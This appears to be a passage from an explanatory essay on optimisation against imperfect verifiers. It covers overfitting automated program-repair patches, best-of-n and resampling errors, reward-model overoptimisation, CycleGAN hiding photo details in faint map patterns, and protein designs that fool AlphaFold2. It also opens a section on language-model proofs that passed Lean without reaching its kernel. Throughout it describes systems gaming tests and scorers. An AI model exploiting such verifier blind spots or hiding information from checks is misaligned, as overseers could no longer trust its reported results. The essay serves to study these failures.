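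GenProg's patches passed a median of 75.0% and a mean of 68.7% of the generated tests. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, because a patch fits the tests used to find it and fails on others. Patches overfit less when the search used a larger share of the instructor's tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix something.

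When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, so that GenProg searched with the generated tests, the patches did much worse. One student's program for finding the median of three numbers had a single flaw that both suites detected. GenProg produced a patch that, in most cases where the second number was smaller than the first, returned the third. Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its numbers were 2, 0 and 1, so the third happened to be the median. The patched program passed all six generated tests but failed two of the instructor's seven, while the student's original had failed only one. The generated suite missed the patch's error even though it ran every branch of the correct solution.

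The students' own fixes overfitted too. On the generated tests, their final programs did not differ significantly from GenProg's patches. This counts against the idea that human intention protects a test suite, but the course set-up offers an explanation. Students couldn't see the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission they learned how many tests their program had passed, which also determined their grade. Smith and colleagues note that beginners' approaches range from careful reasoning to random search. A student who keeps changing the program until it passes more tests is using them much as GenProg does.

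This finding is limited because the programmers were beginners working on tiny programs, and a difference that falls short of statistical significance may still be real. None of these studies checks professional developers' patches with a second test suite, so they don't show how much better an experienced programmer would have done. They do suggest that a test suite is more reliable when the person writing the patch understands the task and is trying to accomplish it, and that human programmers don't always meet these conditions.

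### What better tests could and could not fix

Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a better test suite. They repaired the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every search that had produced one, with the same random starting points. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to catch these and reran the searches, GenProg produced no patches.

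So the wrong patches had not been crowding out correct ones. In the example of the test suite and the shortcut, half of the honest attempts worked, and these would have replaced the shortcut once the blind spot was closed. GenProg found almost no correct patches that could have replaced the wrong ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that its search may have been too close to guesswork, and that the correct patches may have lain outside what it could build by copying and deleting existing statements. A later system, SPR, could in principle construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have constructed only three of them.

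Lehman and colleagues report more encouraging results. In their examples of program repair, researchers corrected the scoring or banned certain behaviour and eventually got improved programs. Both accounts can be true, because researchers who contributed a story had usually persisted with one problem until they solved it, whereas Qi and colleagues repeated the searches for a whole set of bugs. Better tests keep wrong fixes from being accepted, but a person or program still has to produce a correct one.

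Giving the search more kinds of edit can also give it more wrong patches that pass the tests. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined sixteen versions of the search used by SPR and a related system, Prophet. The candidate patches for a bug usually included at most one correct patch, and wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. If there are 100 such wrong patches for every correct one, a search that tries patches in random order and stops at the first one that passes will find a correct patch about once in 101 runs.

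Prophet improves on those odds by trying the most promising candidates first. It learns which kinds of change tend to be right from a large collection of successful human patches. This information comes from outside the test suite and partly makes up for the missing human intention. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with two for GenProg.

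Repair systems that don't edit at random can overfit too. Some work out logically what a piece of code would have to compute for every test to pass, then construct code that does so. Le, Thung and colleagues, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied such systems on the student programs and on another collection of faulty programs, and found that their patches overfitted. A patch can be wrong even when the logic behind it is flawless, because the tests don't fully describe what the program should do.

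### From random edits to language models

The June 2025 programme of ISSTA, a conference on software testing, included a talk by Qi and colleagues marking their 2015 re-examination as a most influential paper. By then much of the work on automatic repair had moved to language models, but a test suite was still the usual verifier. For example, SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bugs and feature requests in Python projects, counts a model's patch as successful if it passes a chosen set of the project's tests.

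A language model has learned from a great deal of human code and can read a description of the bug, so its patches should be correct far more often than GenProg's random edits. That moves it towards the programmer's row in the table above, and makes GenProg's 5 correct patches in 110 a poor guide to its error rate. But developers wrote its tests, like GenProg's, to check a human fix, and left out checks for mistakes they thought a human would not make. Passing the tests is also weaker evidence when the model has tried many patches, since each extra attempt is another chance to produce a wrong patch that the tests miss.

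## Picking the best of many samples with an imperfect scorer

Extra attempts at fixing a bug give both correct and wrong patches more chances to pass. Whether they make the final result less reliable depends on how the developer uses the verifier. Resampling means producing outputs until a yes-or-no verifier, such as a test suite, accepts one. Best-of-n sampling means producing n outputs and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish the two in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and note that the boundary is sometimes unclear.

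Resampling lets wrong outputs through when the developer persists with problems that are too hard for the generator, while best-of-n sampling can let them through even on a single easy problem because n is large.

### Resampling until something passes

Suppose that each output has a probability $p$ of being correct. The verifier passes every correct output and wrongly accepts a fraction $e$ of the incorrect ones. Of everything produced, a share $p$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)e$ is wrong and accepted. The wrong share of the accepted outputs is therefore

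$$\frac{(1-p)e}{p + (1-p)e}$$

With $e$ fixed at 1%, the result depends heavily on how hard the problem is.

| Chance that an output is correct | Average attempts until one passes | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

GenProg's random edits, which were almost never correct, belong near the bottom of this table.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Each attempt is a fresh draw, so on a given problem the first output to pass is equally likely to be wrong whether it came second or two-hundredth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves more generally that the chance of ending with a correct answer is the chance that anything passes, multiplied by the correct share of what passes. More attempts raise the first factor towards 100% but don't change the second. If the verifier also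 rejects some correct outputs, the wrong share is higher because fewer correct outputs pass.

The number of attempts starts to matter when a developer works through many problems of mixed difficulty. For example, a developer might have 100 problems and a generator that is right 50% of the time on half of them and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The verifier is the same as before, and the developer moves on from a problem as soon as an attempt passes.

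| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 3% |
| 10 | 49.9 | 5.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 52.5 | 30.9 | 37% |
| No limit | 54.1 | 45.9 | 46% |

Ten attempts are enough to finish nearly all the easy problems. Removing that limit adds about four correct answers and 41 wrong ones.

The number of attempts is also evidence about whether a single answer is correct, because harder problems tend to take more attempts. In this example, an answer accepted on the first attempt has a 3% chance of being wrong. One accepted on the eleventh has an 87% chance, since an easy problem would almost certainly have had an answer accepted earlier.

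### What happened with real tests and real answer keys

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, which they used as the verifier. They then used much larger test sets, already written by other researchers, to find out which accepted programs were wrong. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each language model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

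In one task, a model had to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its program also cut off the decimals, turning 2.7 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than single attempts by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap.

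In the paper, the model Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct programs in 87% of attempts on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the original tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong programs. By the formula above, about 4% of the accepted programs would be wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a developer should allow before giving up. They valued a correct program at 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free, and with a high enough penalty the best limit was zero.

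The wrong share rose with the number of attempts, as in the 100-problem example, because the models had solved the easy tasks early. It rose steeply for some models and much more gradually for others, including the Code Llama family. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, so using a single value of $e$ for a whole test suite is a simplification.

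Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, answer each problem up to eight times, and a verifier compared its final answers with an answer key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from.

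They judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when two attempts had been enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With 100 solutions per group, the difference between the first two figures could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. The first group also excludes the easiest problems, because a problem counted only if at least one of the two answers had failed.

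These percentages are high for a verifier with an answer key, probably because the standard of correctness was strict. Rao and colleagues also had two language models recheck solutions, and told them to fail any solution with unsound reasoning, even if the final answer was right. The human checkers presumably applied the same standard. An owner who needed only the final answers would count far fewer wrong acceptances. Both language models found fewer faults than the people did, but the percentages they found also roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

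In another experiment, Rao and colleagues changed 20% of the answer key's entries to 0. The search found a solution that matched a false entry 4.3% of the time with two samples per problem, and 28.1% of the time with 16. A constant 2.2% chance per sample would produce almost the same figures, 4.3% and 30%. The samples need not have become worse, because a longer search had more chances to match an error already in the key.

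Adding a second verifier helps less than one might hope, because verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as verifiers. If most verifiers accept a wrong answer, a majority vote will accept it too, even though a single verifier might have rejected it.

### The optimiser's curse

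Best-of-n sampling needs a verifier that gives scores. For language models, this is often a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. We can treat each score as the output's true quality plus an error. When there are many samples, the one with the highest score is usually high in quality, but its score is usually also inflated by error.

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best will on average turn out worse than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. An auction winner who overpays for a $10 item suffers from the same effect, and so does anyone who tests several private versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score.

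How much the winner's score overstates its quality depends on the scorer's error. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The winner's advantage in score then divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the advantage comes from error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs will then score about 4.6 points above average, where one point is the standard deviation of quality, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 points above average.

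That is disappointing but not harmful, because the user still gets a much better output than a random one, and a larger n always helps. Smith and Winkler proposed shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. This removes the disappointment, but it doesn't change which option is chosen if all the estimates are equally noisy.

The result changes if very large errors are more common than under a normal curve. Suppose, in the same example, that the scorer has a blind spot for a phrase that happens to appear in one output in 1,000. The phrase adds 10 points to the output's score but has nothing to do with its quality.

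| n | True quality of the winner, no blind spot | True quality, with blind spot | Winner's score, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 12.1 |

A sample of 100 rarely contains the phrase. A sample of 1,000 contains it at least once 63% of the time, and an output with the phrase then wins however poor it is. In a sample of 10,000, about ten outputs contain the phrase and the winner is one of them, so it is only about as good as the best of 10. The score rises down the table, while the true quality peaks somewhere above n = 100 and then drops.

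The phrase adds only a hundredth of a point to the average score, so it would barely show up in a validation sample. Most winners of a best-of-1,000 selection come from the top thousandth of scores, and a thousand ordinary outputs contain, on average, only one output that high. Checking a few dozen such outputs would mean scoring tens of thousands.

Iyengar gives the general rule for outputs that are either right or wrong. As n grows, the chance that the selected output is correct approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all outputs a developer would have accepted. When n is large, the safety of best-of-n sampling therefore depends on how reliable the verifier's top scores are, which can be better or worse than its average accuracy suggests.

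### Measuring selection in nats and bits

To compare best-of-10 with best-of-1,000, researchers measure how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator produces by itself. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

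For best-of-n sampling, the calculation is short. Rank every possible output by score, and let $u$ be the share of outputs that score lower than a given one. That output wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which has a probability of $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ samples could have been the one to produce it. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The logarithm of this factor is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ among winners is $-1/n$, so

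$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or 5.9 nats, which is 8.5 bits. People also describe picking one item from 1,000 as about 10 bits of selection, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A rule that accepted only outputs in the top thousandth would have a divergence of about 10 bits. Best-of-1,000 is a little weaker, because 37% of the time none of the 1,000 outputs is in the top thousandth.

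The formula is exact if no two outputs can tie, and an upper limit if they can. Ties matter a great deal for yes-or-no verifiers. If a test suite passes half of all outputs, keeping one that passed at most doubles an output's probability, which is one bit of selection, however many samples the developer draws.

The pressure in resampling can also be measured this way, with the divergence equal to the logarithm of one over the pass rate. On the 100 problems in the earlier example, the developer applied about 1 bit of selection to each easy problem and, with no limit on attempts, 6.5 bits to each hard one. Resampling until something passes therefore applies the most pressure to the problems where the generator is weakest.

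*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed, selection with a divergence of $K$ nats can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and a perfect verifier would achieve 3.2. Gains therefore rise roughly with the square root of the divergence while the verifier is reliable, which makes the square root a convenient scale for seeing where the verifier becomes unreliable.

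### The gold and proxy experiments of 2022

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as selection against a reward model gets stronger. Having people rate enough outputs would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

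Gao and colleagues had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy's scores either to pick answers by best-of-n sampling or as rewards to train the generator by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

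$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

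With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. It would take about 200 billion samples to lose the whole gain. In practice, someone using best-of-n sampling with such a proxy would waste compute and lose some quality, but would hardly ever get something worse than a random output.

Gao and colleagues chose the two formulas by trial, so the good fit on the original data is weak evidence for them. There is better evidence for the best-of-n formula. They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

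Better proxies allowed more selection before the gold score fell. As the proxy grew, $b$ shrank smoothly for both methods. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

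The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise. Such noise would make the gold score flatten relative to the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that selection picked answers outside the range the proxy had learned from. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. This is the same kind of error as the 10-point phrase, but it sets in gradually.

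The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. It is a reward model built on the same family of language models as the proxies, and an answer that both models overrate would count as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Quality could therefore start to fall earlier than their curves show.

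### Why equal divergence does not mean equal pressure

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score or do the same amount of damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that divergence is a good scale within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

This is because KL divergence counts every change to the outputs, relevant or not. Training may change which phrases a model uses most, which raises the divergence even if it affects neither score. A small, well-aimed change can exploit a blind spot in the proxy while barely raising the divergence. So limiting a training run to 6 nats does not make it as safe as best-of-1,000 sampling with the same proxy.

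When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. They also tried penalising divergence during training, a common precaution. In their set-up, the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

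### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests whether the curve for reinforcement learning still applies to these methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human-written one. The curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic. Quality still rose and then fell without a separate reward model, which suggests that the cause is learning from limited comparisons rather than any particular kind of verifier.

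Aouad and colleagues repeated the original design with much larger models to test how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score.

The best achievable gain grew slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth was slow.

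Their theory also suggests how much selection a given amount of data can support. The maximum gain from selection depends on the smaller of the divergence and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the problem. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, for example, the limit stops rising once the divergence reaches about 7.6 nats, which takes best-of-n sampling around 5,400 samples. More samples don't raise the limit beyond that point because the proxy's training data constrains it.

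This bound levels off, so it explains why gains stop, but not why the gold scores in the 2022 experiments came back down. Explaining that decline requires another factor, such as a proxy that gives its highest scores to wrong answers. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, and they simulated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting existing samples instead of training a generator. They list human preferences and real training as future work.

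Best-of-n sampling reweights the generator's outputs but leaves the generator unchanged. No output can become more than n times as likely as before, so a blind spot that the generator hits once in a billion outputs will almost never be picked from 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, and each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's divergence from the original generator grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n sampling's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

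## Gradient descent that hid data inside an image

Best-of-n sampling and GenProg's random edits both depend on a suitable variant turning up by chance. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, instead calculates which changes would improve the score and then makes them. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, describe what happened when it trained two networks to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. The networks scored well because the maps carried details of the photographs in a pattern too faint to see. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.)

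### Following the slope

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Developers choose a measure of error, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce it, using a method called gradient descent. For each parameter, the program works out how much the error would change if that parameter went up slightly. Suppose raising one parameter by 0.01 would cut the error by 0.002, while raising another by 0.01 would add 0.001. The program raises the first parameter a little, lowers the other by half as much, and then recalculates with the new values.

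The gradient is the full list of these sensitivities. The backpropagation algorithm computes all of them in one backward pass through the calculation, using about as much computation as running the network a few times. Testing the parameters one by one would take at least one run per parameter.

The gradient's advantage over random search grows with the number of values that can change. Suppose a score adds 5,000 numbers and subtracts another 5,000, and each number can move up or down by 0.01. Random moves mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 1, while moves that all follow the gradient raise it by 100.

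Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly. A test suite that only passes or fails a program provides no gradient, so reinforcement learning estimates one from many scored samples. But if the verifier is a neural network, backpropagation can run through it. The gradient then shows which features of an output the verifier responds to, including features unrelated to the real goal.

Selection can only spread a wrong method that already exists, but gradient descent can build one from scratch if each small step improves the score. The process still involves no planning, since each step uses only the slope at the current point.

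### Photographs, maps and two checks

CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, the map generator, turned photographs into maps, and another, the photo generator, turned maps into photographs.

Training checked the generators' output for realism and for recovery. For realism, two other networks, called discriminators, learned to tell real maps and photographs from generated ones, and the generators' scores improved when the discriminators failed. For recovery, the photo generator produced a reconstruction of each photograph from the map generated from it, and the program measured how much the reconstruction differed from the original. The program also ran the recovery check in the other direction, from map to photograph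 and back.

The recovery check was meant to tie each map to its photograph. Without it, the map generator could have produced a realistic map of somewhere else. The designers hoped the photo generator could recreate the photograph only if the map visibly showed what was in it.

But a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so the same map fits a vast number of different photographs. If the map generator had drawn only ordinary maps, no amount of training could have removed the remaining recovery error. A shortcut could reduce that error, just as a shortcut can raise the pass rate on a test suite that fails half of all honest attempts.

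Chu and colleagues gave the trained system a photograph it had not seen, which included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the generated map, yet the photo generator put the dots back exactly. The researchers found similar results with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and after training CycleGAN on other image sets.

Unlike GenProg's overfitting, which a second test suite exposed, this problem would not have shown up in a test on new photographs. The networks had learned a way to hide details that worked on images they had never seen, so the recovery error was low on those too.

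### How they found the signal

When Chu and colleagues strongly increased the local contrast, fine variation appeared in areas of the map that had looked empty. A real map from the training set, processed the same way, did not show this pattern.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured the average change in 50 rebuilt photographs. The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too little to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, a file format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied slowly across the image had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variation rather than in the roads and buildings that a person sees.

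The researchers also tested how the signal was organised. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, then made another version with the tree in a different place. They recorded how each edit changed the generated map and added both changes to the original map. The photo generator then produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected faults. One tree's signal extended far beyond the spot where the tree stood, although the tree still appeared when the researchers removed the distant part. Adding the same signal to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree, so the code did not simply use one fixed mark for each object.

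Finally, they chose a target photograph and an arbitrary map, and used gradient descent to adjust the map until the photo generator produced the target. This worked with almost any starting map, and the adjusted map looked the same as the original.

### Training as an attack on the photo generator

The adjusted map is an adversarial example, an input with a small change chosen to make a network produce a wrong output or one the attacker has picked. Such changes can be invisible because an image has many thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to them add up if each one goes in the right direction. The sum of 10,000 numbers could move so far for the same reason.

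Chu and colleagues point out that CycleGAN's training solves almost the same problem as their attack. In the attack, they searched for a map that would make the photo generator output a chosen photograph. In training, the recovery check teaches the map generator to produce maps that make the photo generator output the original photograph. The researchers describe training as "continually mounting an adversarial attack" on the photo generator.

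Unlike most targets of an attack, the photo generator was also learning, and each update made it better at reading the signal. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed for a convincing adversarial example shrank as training went on, and they describe the photo generator as cooperating. Earlier attacks of this kind on variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, had needed visible changes, which suggests that CycleGAN's training had made its networks especially sensitive.

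The maps looked real and the photographs could be recovered from them, so both checks gave good scores. The designers also wanted the map's visible content to carry the information, but neither check measured that. The visible map may still have been reasonably accurate, but a low recovery error was no longer evidence of that.

The system didn't have to represent the idea of hiding to learn to hide data. When a slight variation in a grey roof helped the photo generator place a dot, it reduced the recovery error, so gradient descent strengthened it. Visible dots would have helped too, but they would presumably have lowered the map's realism score, because real maps don't have dots on their roofs. Faint marks reduced the recovery error with little loss of realism. The signal came from the recovery check, where the two generators were improving a shared score. CycleGAN's contest between the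 generators and the discriminators was only about whether images looked real.

Chu and colleagues suggest, for future work, giving the map an extra channel, a separate layer of data that could openly hold the missing details. The networks could then pass the recovery check without hiding anything in the picture.

### Why learned scorers respond to faint patterns

The photo generator learned its sensitivity alongside the network that exploited it. But networks trained alone on ordinary images can also be sensitive to changes that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that much of this sensitivity comes from real patterns in the data. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so the classifier uses anything that helps predict the label, whether an ear, a tail or a faint texture. Some of these patterns are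 "non-robust", meaning that they predict the label in ordinary images but a small change to the image can reverse them.

To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

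| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled, each class always moved to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. A critic, Gabriel Goh, found that a little of the accuracy in the middle row could come from visible features that the alterations had slightly shifted. That can't explain the accuracy in the bottom row, where the visible features pointed to the wrong class and would have lowered the score. The new classifiers must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary images.

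This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same patterns. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such patterns and do not transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully apart.

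People may also be partly able to see these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them.

### Designing proteins against AlphaFold

The CycleGAN experiments can't show how often current systems hide information this way. They involved one design from 2017, in which the photo generator learned to read the signal. Many developers instead optimise against a fixed verifier. Recent evidence about that situation comes from protein design, where the results were tested in the laboratory.

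A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, a neural network, predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score. Designers can also use it to find a sequence for a shape they want, by starting with a random sequence and changing it until AlphaFold2 confidently predicts that shape. As *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains, training uses the gradient to change a network's parameters, whereas this kind of design uses it to change the input. Chu and colleagues also used the gradient to change an input when they adjusted a map to produce a chosen photograph.

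Frank, Khoshouei and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable protein design using optimization in a relaxed sequence space*, let each position in the protein chain hold a blend of all 20 amino acids during the search. No such protein could exist, but the blend can change smoothly, so gradient descent can work on it. When they searched from these blends for real sequences, they found some whose predicted shapes matched the design, but few of those worked in the laboratory. They note that AlphaFold2's predictions hardly change under many mutations, which may limit its ability to tell valid sequences from adversarial ones.

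Their working method keeps the shape but replaces the sequence with a new one generated by ProteinMPNN, a network trained to find sequences that fold into a given shape. Of 76 proteins they tested in bulk, 58% had the expected size, and detailed structures of five others closely matched the designs. Gradient descent had often found sound shapes, even with unsound sequences.

This failure can occur without gradients. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) searched by random mutation and tested 150 designs in which AlphaFold2 had high confidence. Bacteria produced virtually none of them in soluble form. After ProteinMPNN rewrote the sequences, bacteria produced 71 of 96 designs at high levels. Wicky and colleagues suspected that the original search had generated adversarial sequences. They thought the rewritten ones were less likely to be adversarial,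 partly because AlphaFold2 had evaluated only dozens of candidates for each shape, compared with hundreds of steps in the original search.

They also ran the sequences through a different predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold. It gave no confident prediction for most of the failed designs but succeeded with almost all the rewritten ones. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* recommends this kind of check, on the grounds that two independently trained predictors are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. The RoseTTAFold result supports that, but adversarial images that fool one network can also fool another, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on agreement between predictors.

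ProteinMPNN has learned biases of its own. In *Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues*, Goverde, Pacesa and colleagues (2024) tried to design soluble versions of shapes that normally occur only in cell membranes. None of their initial AlphaFold2 designs could be produced in soluble form. The standard ProteinMPNN kept restoring the water-repelling surfaces of membrane proteins, probably because it had seen similar shapes in training. When they retrained it on soluble proteins only, 10 of 13 designs for one shape and 13 of 15 for another were soluble.

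AlphaFold2 can accept bad sequences even when they haven't been optimised to fool it. In *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026) randomly replaced 30% of the amino acids in natural proteins. When also given related natural sequences, AlphaFold2 still passed more than 60% of the damaged versions at a lenient threshold. Without them, it passed almost none, even with only 20% replaced. Korbeld and colleagues did not make these proteins, but energy calculations suggested that many were physically implausible. Most designers of entirely new proteins leave out the related sequences, so the 60% figure doesn't apply directly to the failures above.

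Some newer systems avoid enough of the problem to be useful. *ESMFold Hallucinates Native-Like Protein Sequences* tests design against ESMFold, a predictor that includes a language model of proteins. It reports that the resulting sequences look more natural than those designed against AlphaFold and are more likely to be produced successfully, though less so than sequences rewritten by ProteinMPNN. In *TorchCraft*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used gradients through AlphaFold3 to design small proteins and antibody fragments that bind to chosen targets. For each type of binder, they found working designs for all four targets without rewriting any sequences.

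Besides AlphaFold3's confidence, TorchCraft's score for the small proteins included a term that kept the mix of amino acids close to that of sequences written by ProteinMPNN, and its score for the antibody fragments used a language model of antibodies. Liu and colleagues also filtered 3,000 designs for each small-protein target before choosing which to test, so the successes don't show what share of the raw designs would have worked. In their computer benchmarks, they scored both types of protein with the same AlphaFold3 parameters that had guided the design, and they warn against treating those pass rates as experimental success rates.

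## Reinforcement learning and the Lean proof checker

AlphaFold2 learned from examples, so its users expect some mistakes. A proof checker is supposed to make none, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey, discussed earlier, lists it among the verifiers that a model cannot trick. In spring 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a theorem-proving model, and readers soon found that some of the proofs the checker had accepted proved nothing. These proofs had never reached the part of the software that applies the rules of logic, which were themselves sound.

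### How Lean handles a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. In *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes a design built on a small trusted kernel, with proofs that other programs can check independently. The rest of the software that users deal with, the front end, is much larger.

A mathematician types a theorem and then a proof, mostly in tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "use that lemma". The front end expands the tactics into a complete formal proof, and the kernel checks it. If the proof is valid, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its record of everything that later proofs may use. Bugs in the front end should therefore do little harm as long as every proof reaches the kernel, which should reject the bad ones.

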